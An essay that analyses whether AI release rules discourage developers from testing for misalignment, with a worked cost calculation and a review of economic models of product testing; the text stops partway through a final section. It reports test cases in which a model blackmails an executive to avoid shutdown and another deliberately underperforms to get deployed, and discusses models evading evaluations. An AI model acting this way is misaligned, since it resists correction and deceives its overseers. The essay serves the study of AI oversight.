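# Incentives to avoid looking for misalignment when only demonstrated danger blocks an AI release

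## Two release standards and the incentives each is said to create

A company deciding whether to release a new AI model relies partly on tests of how the model behaves. Two kinds of rule can connect those tests to the decision. Under a rule-in standard, the company may release the model unless someone has demonstrated that it is dangerous. Under a rule-out standard, the company may release the model only once someone, normally the company itself, has shown that the danger is absent or acceptably low. Critics of rule-in standards argue that they give developers a reason not to look for danger, since testing can stop a release but is not needed to permit one. Critics of rule-out standards argue that they reward developers for choosing, designing or reporting evidence in ways that favour a finding of safety.

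### Misalignment, tests and release decisions

The danger at issue is misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims or act in ways its developer did not intend, such as deceiving users or exceeding its authorisation. This differs from misuse, in which a model does what a malicious person asks. Developers cannot tell whether a model is misaligned by reading its code, because they do not write its behaviour line by line. They train it on enormous quantities of data and then reward the outputs they like, and the model can learn to earn the reward in ways nobody wanted. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, places the results on a scale of severity. Ordinary mistakes, such as invented facts, are at the mild end. At the far end would be a lasting aim incompatible with human control, which no study has yet demonstrated in a deployed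 model. The worst known cases lie in between, such as a model hiding information or breaking one instruction to satisfy another because doing so helps it towards a goal.

In one of the primer's example tests, researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put a model in a simulated company and let it read fictional emails. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The model then threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. This threat counts as a finding of misalignment. If the model had carried on with its work or objected politely, the test would have produced a null result, meaning that it found no misalignment.

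A null result of this sort covers only one staged situation. CSIS notes that a model may behave differently when it has memory or tools, pursues a goal over a long period, or has reason to believe it is being tested. In research by OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research, a model taking a chemistry test came across a note that too high a score would prevent its deployment, and reasoned that it should answer only some of the questions correctly. A test's sensitivity is the probability that it finds misalignment when misalignment is present. A developer has a good deal of control over sensitivity, because more trials, more varied scenarios and more skilled testers tend to raise it.

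OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, when models run in closed-off environments, from internal deployment and then external deployment, when models are released to the public. It places alignment testing at the internal stage. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits that put a model under stress as sources of evidence. The company also pays outside organisations to test models before release, and its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes their assessments as one input to its deployment decisions.

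### One null result under each standard

Suppose a developer runs the blackmail scenario 200 times and the model never threatens anyone. Under a rule-in standard the developer may go ahead, because nobody has demonstrated danger. (It could also have gone ahead without running the scenario at all, and the critics' argument turns on this.)

Under a rule-out standard, the developer must show that the risk is low, and 200 runs without blackmail are not nearly enough to show that. If the runs are independent, they support 95% confidence that the true rate of blackmail in the tested scenario is below about 1.5%. They don't support any such figure for other scenarios, and they are even weaker evidence if the model recognised the test.

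Proposed rule-out thresholds are far stricter than that. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators name categories of risk and set a maximum for each, and its illustrative maximum for AI systems escaping human control is 1 in 100,000. The approach is modelled on industries such as nuclear power, where reactor designers must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. The probability of a catastrophe and the rate of bad behaviour per test run are different quantities, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Still, the strictness of the threshold helps explain why the proposal would have developers offer evidence about the model's internal workings and training as well as test counts. For instance, a developer might show that its tools can distinguish between two models with identical outputs, one of which has learned to disregard instructions when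 it infers that the evaluator is not paying attention.

How informative a null result is also depends on what the test is for. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) credits the researcher Luca Righetti with the observation that a model that cannot do the task in a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, while a model that can do it is not necessarily dangerous. This works because testers can make the task easier than causing the real harm. If a model cannot answer questions about biology, it is unlikely to guide a novice through building a biological weapon. Even then, *Safety Cases* (2024), an early guide to structured arguments that an AI system is safe, holds that the developer needs a wide margin, because later modifications can add to the model's capabilities. Misalignment tests have no obvious equivalent of the easier task. A model that does not blackmail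 anyone in a staged office may still be able to, and it may have behaved well because it recognized that the scenario was staged. So the two standards probably differ more for misalignment than for capabilities.

Company policies mix the two standards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined that the model needed stricter safeguards, but it "could not rule out" the need and applied them as a precaution. This is rule-out reasoning, though it led to extra safeguards rather than a blocked release. Since February 2026, the company has put less weight on such binary thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to Section 2 of an online digest of its report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

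### The argument in steps

The case against rule-in standards runs as follows.

1. Under a rule-in standard, a finding of misalignment can block a release.
2. A null result cannot unlock a release, because the developer was free to release the model without it.
3. So, as far as the release is concerned, a test exposes the developer to a possible loss and offers no possible gain.
4. A developer that wants to release the model will therefore test less, or with less sensitive tests, than it would if it needed a clean result.

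If this is right, a rule that blocks release only for demonstrated danger can reduce how much danger anyone demonstrates. A modest chance of a finding that would hurt the developer is enough to discourage it from looking, unless other reasons to look outweigh that risk. This holds even if the developer does not want to do harm or expect its model to be misaligned.

Step 3 is only about the release decision, and developers can have other reasons to test, such as improving the product, satisfying customers, or avoiding a disaster that would ruin them. These reasons might outweigh the incentive to avoid looking for misalignment. The argument holds only if three premises are true, and each is a question of fact.

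Step 1 assumes that a finding blocks release, but it may not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a pattern it calls indifference, in which developers under competitive pressure discover a risk and release anyway. A company's own rules can also allow this. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the company can report that it considers the risk from the industry as a whole unacceptably high and still proceed. Developers have less reason to avoid testing when findings are not binding, but a standard they can override does not stop them from releasing dangerous models.

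The argument also assumes that misalignment is hard to fix once found. If a developer can fix the behaviour with a week of further training, finding it delays release by a week and results in a better model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff observed failures that the pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company suspended access. OpenAI then built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring and restored limited access. This case does not show how often repair is that straightforward. A developer that retrains a model until the failures stop appearing may also have removed only the signs of misalignment that its tests detect, and not the misalignment itself.

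Finally, the incentive to avoid looking for misalignment exists only if the developer bears little of the harm. A company that bore all the harm from releasing a misaligned model would want to know about the problem before anyone else did. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) attributes the incentive to make safe products to the market, liability law, regulation and motives other than profit, such as a general wish not to do harm. It warns that liability and regulation could be too slow to keep up with rapid technical progress. The developer's private cost of harm is the part of the damage that reaches it through lawsuits, lost customers or lost reputation. Given the value of the release and the chance of misalignment, one can calculate how large that cost must be for testing to be worthwhile.

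### Early statements

The argument grew out of a 2023 debate about what developers should promise. ARC Evals, a testing group that later became the nonprofit METR, was promoting policies that would commit a company to specific safeguards if its models turned out to have specific dangerous capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, under the name "if-then commitments". Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and must delay deployment if it does not.

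A critic on an AI safety forum wrote that commitments conditional on risks would be welcome, but that these were conditional on "risks that we notice", which was clearly inadequate. The critic argued that without a breakthrough in understanding, tests could show that a model was dangerous but not that it was safe. This objection is about knowledge and false confidence, so it would hold even if every developer tested as hard as it could.

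Another forum essay reported that some people working on tests thought companies should be free to deploy a model as long as evaluators could not find anything wrong with it. The essay called this a dangerous precedent and proposed that developers submit positive evidence of safety to a government body for review, much as drug companies do. The replies were mixed. One reader pointed out that drug regulators have kept safe and effective medicines off the market. Another thought that demanding proof of safety amounted to banning AI development, since nobody knew what such a proof would look like. A third suggested replacing "burden of proof" with "burden of evidence". That seems the better phrase, since the Carnegie Endowment primer also concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely. A rule-out standard that developers could meet would therefore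 have to require only that the risk be "acceptably low".

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes more clearly the motive for not looking. Casper and colleagues were responding to several politicians and researchers who had argued, in debates over AI legislation, that governments should hold off on demanding rules until there is strong evidence of harm. They replied that a high bar for evidence can make the evidence harder to get, because companies that are not required to document dangers have a "perverse incentive" to suppress the documentation. They therefore distinguished rules that limit what developers may do with their systems from rules about process, such as duties to assess risks and report incidents. They argued that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone the first kind but is a reason to adopt the second kind sooner. They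 were writing about legislation rather than single releases, and they supported the incentive claim with legal advice, court precedent and the history of industries such as tobacco. They did not measure whether AI developers test less when findings can hurt them.

### What avoidance can look like

The crudest way for a developer to avoid a finding is not to run the test. A developer can also test shallowly, without faking anything, by using few trials, a narrow scope, weak methods or little time. This is harder to spot because the null result looks much like one from a good test unless the reader knows how the testers worked. A model that seems to lack an ability may display it after different prompting or further training, or with better tools, so the Carnegie Endowment primer recommends giving experienced people the time and resources to get the best performance out of it.

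A developer can also put off looking for misalignment by scheduling a thorough test for the week before launch, when a finding would be most disruptive and least welcome, or for after the launch. But misalignment can matter well before release, while a model is in training or working inside the company. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, accordingly argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward).

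Avoidance can also begin after someone has noticed a problem, when people decline to write it down. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns about an engineer who spots a possible liability in a design and emails a supervisor, because the email may later implicate the company in court. Testers may also withhold what they know from the executive who approves the release, so that the executive can truthfully report having seen no evidence of danger. In both cases someone at the company knows about the problem, but it is missing from the records or unknown to the leaders. Hiding a known problem from the public is different because the decision-makers do know about it.

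None of these patterns proves intent. Strategic ignorance means choosing not to learn something because knowing it would be burdensome, for instance by creating a duty to act. But a developer can end up with the same thin testing because good tests are expensive, skilled testers are scarce and the launch date is fixed. The methods are also young, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that evaluation is generally considered an immature science, or even an "art". This kind of under-investment can happen without anyone deciding to look away. A developer that had merely under-invested would accept a free, instant and accurate test, whereas one practising strategic ignorance would find a reason to refuse it. The difference matters for policy because cheaper and better tests would cure under-investment but, if anything, make strategic ignorance more tempting.

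### The opposite worry

Under a rule-out standard, the developer needs null results, so it has a reason to run many tests, but also to prefer the ones its model will pass and to describe the results generously. Someone then has to judge the evidence, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledges that inadequate cases might sometimes get through because such review is subjective. A 2026 commentary, *GPT-6 Astra*, raises a related concern, objecting that OpenAI drew broad conclusions about a model's alignment from its scores on simulated everyday tasks. A participant in the earlier forum debate feared that if regulators settled on behavioural tests and passing them became synonymous with safety, companies would have little reason left to work on whether their models were deceptive. Shallow testing can therefore benefit developers under either standard, by avoiding findings under a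 rule-in standard and by producing null results under a rule-out one. A rule-out standard adds a reviewer who can refuse the result, and its value depends heavily on whether that reviewer can tell a good test from a poor one.

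## A worked example: what a misalignment test is worth to the developer

According to the argument against rule-in standards, a test can cost a developer its release and cannot win it one. How much this matters depends on a few quantities, and a small calculation shows how they combine. The calculation is only an illustration with invented numbers, which do not estimate anything about a real company or AI system. (Economists have published fuller models: Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that a provider may underinvest in safety because it does not capture the full benefit, and Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study when regulators should require a trial before release.)

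### One test under a rule-in standard

A developer has trained a model, wants to release it, and could first run one test for misalignment. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Symbol | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V | Release value | 100 |
| p | Chance that the model is misaligned | 0.1 |
| d | Test sensitivity | 0.6 |
| c | Cost of the test | 0.5 |
| h | Private cost of harm, if the developer releases a misaligned model | 40 |

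Assume for now that the test never raises a false alarm, and that a finding blocks the release for good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many potential harms from AI affect third parties, and that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The harm to third parties keeps h below the total harm.

If the developer skips the test, it releases the model and gets 100, minus a 10% chance of losing 40. That averages 96.

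If the developer runs the test, there is a 90% chance that the model is sound and the developer gets 100. There is a 4% chance that the model is misaligned and the test misses it, in which case the developer gets 60. In the remaining 6% of cases, the test finds the misalignment and the developer gets nothing. The average is 92.4, or 91.9 after paying for the test, so testing leaves the developer 4.1 worse off.

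There is a shorter way to get this number. The test changes what happens only when the model is misaligned and the test finds it, which has probability p·d. In that case the developer avoids h and gives up V. So:

gain from testing = p·d·(h − V) − c = 0.06 × (40 − 100) − 0.5 = −4.1

Only 0.5 of that loss comes from the test itself, and the other 3.6 comes from the blocking rule. A developer free to ignore the finding would still release the model, since 60 is better than nothing, and would lose only the 0.5.

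This does not contradict Good's Theorem, which holds that someone who can get relevant information for free before choosing should always expect to do at least as well by getting it. Ahmed and Salow set out a proof in *Don't Look Now*. (They go on to argue that the theorem has exceptions, but those don't matter here.) The proof compares choosing now with choosing later *from the same options*, but under a rule-in standard a finding takes away the option to release.

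The proof also requires that testing does not change the value of the developer's options. Liability can violate that condition even where no rule blocks release. Suppose courts are harsher on a company that knew about the misalignment, so that the private cost of harm is 90 after a finding and 40 otherwise. A developer free to ignore the finding would still release, but testing would leave it 3.5 worse off on average, nearly as much as under the blocking rule.

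Even if the test is free, the developer still loses 3.6 by running it. Developers with more reason to suspect their models lose more by testing them. If p is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the loss rises to 11.3.

A larger private cost of harm does change the answer. With h = 200, the gain from testing is +5.5. The break-even value of h is V + c/(p·d), or about 108 here, so the developer must stand to lose slightly more from releasing a misaligned model than it would gain from the release.

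The same comparison determines what kind of test the developer wants. The table below varies the test's sensitivity and keeps its cost at 0.5.

| Test sensitivity | Gain from testing if h = 40 | Gain from testing if h = 200 | Chance of misalignment after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.1 | +0.5 | 9.1% |
| 0.3 | −2.3 | +2.5 | 7.2% |
| 0.6 | −4.1 | +5.5 | 4.3% |
| 0.9 | −5.9 | +8.5 | 1.1% |

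With h = 40, every improvement in the test makes the developer worse off. If a law or company policy required a misalignment test without specifying how good it had to be, the developer would choose the worst test that qualified if h = 40 and the best if h = 200.

Now suppose that a misaligned model would do 2,000 of harm to society as a whole, and that the only benefit of release is the developer's 100. Replacing h with 2,000 in the formula gives the test a value of 113.5 compared with releasing the model untested, which a rule-in standard permits and which would leave society 100 worse off on average. Compared with not releasing the model at all, the test is worth only 13.5. (If users also benefit from the model, release looks better and both figures change.) By either comparison, society would want the test run even though the developer would not.

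Even a developer with h = 200 has too little reason to improve its test. Raising the sensitivity from 0.6 to 0.8 is worth 2 to the developer and 38 to society, so the developer would turn down an improvement costing 10. It would be under-investing in the ordinary way, without any wish to stay ignorant.

### If the developer can repair the fault

So far, we have assumed that a finding ends the project. Suppose instead that the developer can repair the misalignment and then release the model, at a cost r that includes the delay. A finding now saves the developer h and costs it r, so the gain from testing becomes p·d·(h − r) − c. With h = 40 and r = 10, the gain is +1.3.

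The developer now wants to run the test, even though it still bears only 40 of the 2,000 in harm and a finding still blocks the release until the repair is done. The release value no longer appears in the formula because the developer gets to release the model either way. Testing is worthwhile for the developer as long as the repair costs less than about 32. If the repair costs more than V, the developer abandons the model and the original formula applies again.

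So the case against rule-in standards depends heavily on how expensive misalignment is to fix, and for some kinds the cost may be falling. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents devised further training to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods largely preserved the models' general abilities and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But public benchmarks already measured all ten failures, so the study provides much less evidence about the cost of fixing faults that nobody has learned to measure, which are the ones a developer would most need to look for.

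If the repair removes the misalignment only half the time, and otherwise just hides it from the tests, the developer's gain shrinks from +1.3 to +0.1. The test's value to society roughly halves, from 118.9 to 58.9. Under a rule-in standard, the developer can release the model in both cases, so it has little reason to find out whether the repair removed the misalignment or only hid it.

### What a null result tells an outsider

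Consider an outsider, such as a regulator or customer, who also starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of misalignment. The developer announces that it tested the model and found nothing.

Out of every 100 such models, 90 are sound and 10 are misaligned. A test with a sensitivity of 0.6 misses 4 of the misaligned ones, so the chance of misalignment after a null result is 4 in 94, or 4.3%. A test with a sensitivity of 0.1 misses 9, so the chance is 9 in 99, or 9.1%, barely lower than the original 10%.

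A 5% chance of losing 2,000 cancels the gain of 100, so the chance of misalignment must be below 5% for release to be worthwhile for society. Only a pass on the better test brings it below that threshold, but both developers can truthfully say that they tested for misalignment and found none.

A sensitivity of 0.6 is probably a high estimate for current tests. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours (flattery, for instance, or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests), and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated the models. With ordinary chat access, it identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With the best additional tool, which used a second model to write varied prompts, it succeeded in 58.0%. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models, averaging 51.3%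 across the tools on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest.

In the worked example, a sensitivity of 35.5% leaves a 6.7% chance of misalignment after a null result, and 58.0% leaves 4.5%. The choice of tool alone would determine whether the model was above or below the 5% line. These sensitivities are only a rough guide to real audits. The agent was helped by being told that there was something to find and by having ten guesses at what it was, but it was also a fairly small model with a fixed budget.

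Sensitivity also depends on the number of prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that produces a harmful output once in every 1,000 prompts. A widely used set of 313 prompts would miss the behaviour 73.1% of the time, a sensitivity of about 0.27. Reaching 0.95 would take roughly 3,000 prompts, more than any of the eight test sets in the review contained. If the model misbehaves once in 100 prompts, 299 are enough. A developer can therefore keep sensitivity to rare behaviours low just by using a standard test and adding no more prompts.

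In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find the same weakness in published tests of what models can do. Several widely cited results reporting that a model lacked a dangerous capability had too little statistical power to support the accompanying policy claims. The paper also describes a procedure that checks results as they come in and needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. In the example, this lowers c without lowering d.

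Developers can also make tests more realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that simulated deployment gives informative estimates of how often a model will misbehave after release. In these simulations, unlike in traditional tests, the models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as they did in real use. The method also works with public chat data, so outsiders could use it without access to a company's private logs.

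*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) warns that future AI systems will probably be aware enough of their situation to make tests uninformative, especially tests not designed with this in mind. If a misaligned model recognised every test and behaved well, the sensitivity would be zero, and the chance of misalignment would stay at 10% however many trials the developer ran.

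### Reporting the best of five tests

To show the effect of a rule-out standard, the example needs a test that can also fail a sound model. Suppose a sound model passes with probability 0.9 and a misaligned one with probability 0.2.

If a single pass is enough for approval, running the test once is worth 81.7 to the developer, even with h = 40. Under the rule-in standard, the first test left it 4.1 worse off. A rule-out standard therefore gets developers to test, but a problem arises when a model fails and the developer tries again.

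Suppose the developer runs up to five independent tests and reports only the best result. A misaligned model fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so it passes at least one 67% of the time, compared with 20% with one test. A sound model almost always passes at least one. An outsider who thinks the developer ran only one test will infer a 2.4% chance of misalignment from the pass, when the true chance is 7.0%. Society's break-even point is 5%, so the outsider would approve a release they should refuse.

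An honest developer could do this too. Out of 100 models, 17 fail the first test, and 9 of those 17 are sound. So when a model fails once, its developer can reasonably say the result was probably a false alarm and run the test again. About 9 of these sound models and 5 of the misaligned ones then pass on one of the four extra tests. A developer that only wants to avoid rejecting sound models would run the same tests, and send the regulator the same report, as one that only wants to release its product.

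Drug manufacturers face this problem when they test batches of medicine. *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), objects to "testing into compliance", in which a firm repeats a test until it gets a pass and then disregards the failures without scientific justification. But the guidance also describes a batch that narrowly fails one test and then comfortably passes seven retests. If a thorough investigation finds nothing wrong with the batch or its production, the manufacturer might reasonably release it. The FDA wants firms to set the maximum number of retests in advance, and to report and consider every result unless they can trace a failure to a laboratory error.

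In the example, reporting all five test results would let the regulator distinguish between models that look identical when the developer reports only its best result. A model that passes four of the five tests has about a 0.2% chance of being misaligned, while a model that passes one has about a 99% chance. With the full results, the regulator could approve the first and refuse the second.

AI companies have already used this kind of selection to compete on performance. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how companies could privately enter several versions of a model in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and publish only the best one. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. According to earlier research cited in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026), Meta tested 27 versions before one release.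 The developer in the example tests one model repeatedly instead of choosing between versions, but the statistical problem is similar.

Yang and Chen's main point is that related attempts inflate the best result less than independent ones do. In their scenarios, 27 related versions needed the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Five misalignment tests that share most of their scenarios would be related in the same way. If they were equivalent to only two independent tests, the true chance of misalignment after a reported pass would be 3.9% rather than 7.0%. The best-of-five figure of 7.0% is therefore close to a worst case for five tests of this quality.

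### Why both standards go wrong when V is greater than h

Under both standards, whether the developer gains or loses from missing misalignment depends on V − h, its earnings from releasing a model that is certainly misaligned. With h = 40, those earnings are 60. Under the rule-in standard, the developer protects them by testing little or not at all. Under the rule-out standard, it does so by repeating the test. Raising a misaligned model's chance of passing from 20% to 67% earns the developer 2.8 on average. With h = 200, the same increase costs it 4.7.

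A developer with h = 200 might still retest after a failure to rescue a sound model, but it would consider all the results together. After two failures and then a pass, the chance of misalignment is 61% and releasing the model would lose the developer money on average, so it would want more evidence even if the regulator was satisfied. The developer with h = 40 has no such reason to wait and would release the model after any pass.

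### What the example leaves out

False alarms would weaken the conclusion about rule-in standards. If the test in the first calculation wrongly flagged one sound model in ten, and each false alarm blocked a release, this would reduce the value of testing to the developer by 9. With h = 200, the gain of 5.5 would become a loss of 3.5. So a developer could bear more harm than the release is worth and still avoid the test because of its false alarms. False alarms may also be a problem in practice. When Sheshadri and colleagues used a technique meant to make models more honest, the models often reported misalignment that they did not have.

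The example also treats every result as a clear yes or no. Anthropic says that the capability levels it had set in advance as triggers for stricter safeguards proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Signs of misalignment could easily be just as hard to interpret. If only half of all findings counted as demonstrations of danger, and the developer released the model despite the other half, its loss from testing would fall from 4.1 to 2.3, making it less reluctant to test. But the test's value to society would also fall, from 113.5 to 56.5, because fewer findings would block a release.

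Competition matters mostly because it makes delay more costly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals. If those losses raised the cost of repair from 10 to 35, the developer's gain of 1.3 from testing would become a loss of 0.2. So the developer may not want to look for misalignment even if it is technically easy to repair.

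Finally, V and h differ between people within a company. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date may lose little if the model later does harm. A safety researcher may gain nothing from the launch and would be proud to find a serious fault. The same company could test thoroughly or barely at all, depending on which of them chooses the test.

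## Economic models of firms that test their own products

Long before anyone tested an AI model for misalignment, economists were writing about firms that preferred not to learn about their own products. Their models include buyers who draw conclusions from a firm's silence and regulators who consider how firms will respond to their rules, both of which the calculation with one developer and one test left out. In some models, the firm may sell whatever it makes and decides only how much to learn about it, which is roughly a developer's position under a rule-in standard. In others, the firm must first persuade a regulator, as under a rule-out standard.

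### Buyers who notice silence

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show that legally requiring firms to disclose everything they know about the dangers of their products can backfire, because firms respond by finding out less.

In their model, each firm makes its own product and doesn't initially know how much harm it does. The firm can pay for a test that reveals the harm exactly, and the test costs some firms more than others. A firm that has tested can prove the result to buyers, for example by having a reputable outside body attest to it, but an untested firm can't prove that it doesn't know the harm. Buyers know how harm varies across products in general, and the model initially assumes that nobody compensates them if a product hurts them.

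Under mandatory disclosure, buyers can trust that a silent firm never tested, so they treat its product as average. Under voluntary disclosure, firms announce good results and keep quiet about bad ones. Buyers then become suspicious of silence, but only up to a point, since some silent firms really don't know. (If every firm knew its own risk, silence couldn't last. The safest of the silent firms would speak up so that buyers stopped lumping it in with the rest, then the next safest would, and so on. Economists call this unravelling.)

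In an invented example, a product does harm of either 0 or 40 to each buyer, with equal probability. It costs nothing to make, and its value to buyers is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The table shows the firm's profit per potential buyer at the most profitable price. In the voluntary case, half of all firms test.

| Rule | Profit if the test shows no harm | Profit if the test shows harm of 40 | Profit without testing | Average gain from testing, before its cost |
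|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory disclosure | 25 | 9 | 16 | +1 |
| Voluntary disclosure | 25 | 13.4 | 13.4 | +5.8 |
| Harm blocks sale, buyers reward a pass | 25 | 0 | 16 | −3.5 |
| Harm blocks sale, buyers ignore a pass | 16 | 0 | 16 | −8 |

Requiring the firm to disclose its test results cuts the value of the test to the firm from 5.8 to 1. The firm can no longer hide a bad result by staying silent. Not testing also hurts it less, because buyers no longer suspect that a firm with nothing to report is hiding a bad result. If the test costs 3, the firm would run it only if disclosure were voluntary.

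Either disclosure rule can be better for society. With mandatory disclosure, buyers learn of every bad result firms get, and they don't avoid firms that simply don't know whether their product is safe. With voluntary disclosure, more firms test, and some get good results that lead people to buy a safe product they would otherwise not have bought. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger. In the example, a test is worth 2 to society if the firm sells at cost, so firms test too little under mandatory disclosure and too much under voluntary disclosure.

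These firms can sell their products whatever a test finds, and a firm that knows its product is safe can charge more, so testing has some value even under mandatory disclosure. The last two rows of the table add a rule-in standard. Testing then costs the firm 3.5 on average if buyers pay extra for a product that has passed, and 8 if they don't, as under a bare rule-in standard.

Buyers who are worried enough can reverse this. If the possible harm is 80 instead of 40, an untested product earns only 9, and testing gains the firm 3.5 on average even though a bad result ends the sale. So the argument against rule-in standards is weakest where customers fear the product and can check the test. A business choosing an AI agent to handle its accounts might well pay extra for evidence that the agent keeps to its authorisation, but probably much less for evidence that the model won't harm strangers.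 Polinsky and Shavell don't cover harm to strangers, since in their model a product can hurt only its buyers.

The model also applies to reporting duties. A developer that can keep its findings secret loses little by testing under a rule-in standard, because a secret finding doesn't block the release. A duty to report lets findings block the release, but the developer can then protect the release only by staying ignorant. Polinsky and Shavell point out that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could also control perfectly how much firms test. Actual control fell far short of that. US rules made bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and made mattress manufacturers test for fire resistance but not toxic smoke.

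Liability changes these results only if it is strict. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care in making the product. Firms therefore take enough care, never have to pay, and face the same choice about testing as before. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm however careful it was. Buyers expect full compensation and stop caring about the risk, so the firm gains nothing by announcing a good result or hiding a bad one. The two disclosure regimes therefore become equivalent. The firm still has a reason to test, because it needs to know its future liability to set its price.

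Earlier economists reached different conclusions, mostly because they made different assumptions about the cost of testing and who benefits from it. Polinsky and Shavell (2006) compare these earlier models in a working-paper version of the article. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, assume that testing is free. Firms in their model always test and always disclose, because buyers can't attribute silence to the cost of a test. Farrell (1985), in *Voluntary disclosure*, assumes that testing is costly. Firms then hide bad news, and a duty to disclose may reduce testing, but Farrell does not work out whether mandatory or voluntary disclosure is better for society. Shavell (1994) also assumes that testing is costly, and concludes that mandatory disclosure is always better. Sellers in that model capture everything that buyers gain from the information,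 so they already have the right incentive to test. An AI developer captures only part of the benefit of knowing whether its model is safe, so the 1994 conclusion is hard to apply. Free testing is a reasonable assumption for a public set of prompts that anyone can run in an afternoon, but not for a serious audit.

A firm may also get to choose what kind of test to run. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) examines a seller that doesn't know its product's quality and picks its own test. It finds that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market, and that a regulator could improve matters by raising the standard for a certificate. To do this, the regulator must be able to tell how demanding a certificate is, which for a misalignment test means knowing the test's sensitivity.

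### Liability with a ceiling

A badly misaligned model could cause far more harm than the company that released it could pay for. Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, study a firm whose liability is capped and whom a regulator can penalise only after damage has occurred. The firm starts with some private information about how risky its product is and can investigate further before deciding whether to launch.

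The firm investigates by watching a noisy signal that tends to drift up if the product is dangerous and down if it is safe. Random movement obscures the drift, so it takes time to tell which is happening. The firm pays for as long as it watches. It launches the product once the signal falls below a lower threshold and abandons it once the signal rises above an upper one. If there is no penalty for damage, the firm launches without investigating.

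At the maximum penalty the firm may investigate, but it still launches on weaker evidence than society would want. In the worked example, release was worthwhile for society only if the chance of misalignment was below 5%. A firm with the same 100 to gain, but with its liability capped at 200, would launch at anything below 50% if it had to decide without further evidence. The firm finds launching more attractive than society does, so it is quicker to stop looking. It also has less at stake in getting the answer right, so each day of research seems more expensive to it. If the ceiling were below the firm's profit, a flat penalty would give it no reason to investigate at all, since it would launch whatever it found. (The developer in the worked example, with a private cost of harm of 40, is in that position.)

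The regulator can't raise the penalty above the ceiling, but it can lower it for firms that had strong evidence of safety when they launched. Poggi and Strulovici propose that the regulator assess this evidence after an accident and charge the maximum only if it was weak. This gives the firm a reason to keep investigating after it would otherwise have stopped. In principle, a suitable penalty schedule can make firms wait for evidence as strong as society would want, though the regulator might have to pay very careful firms instead of penalizing them.

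They also find that firms with more reason to suspect their products investigate more. In the worked example, by contrast, a developer with a more suspect model lost more by testing it. The results differ because the firm here still decides whether to launch after a bad result, and information helps it most when the product may well be dangerous. Liability alone therefore discourages testing less than a power to block release does, but it also leaves a reckless firm free to launch.

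The ceiling on liability and the delay until damage occurs both seem realistic for AI. The gauge is harder to accept because it has a single reading, which the firm can't edit and the regulator sees after an accident. If developers could choose which test results to keep on file, a discount for strong evidence would also reward them for reassuring evidence.

### Who controls research and approval

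Under a rule-out standard, a company has to spend money to persuade someone to approve its product. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a company that pays for research and a regulator that decides on approval. Both see the results as they come in. The company profits from approval whether the product is good or bad, while the regulator wants to approve only good products. The company stops its research when the evidence is strong enough to win approval, or so unfavorable that more research isn't worth the cost.

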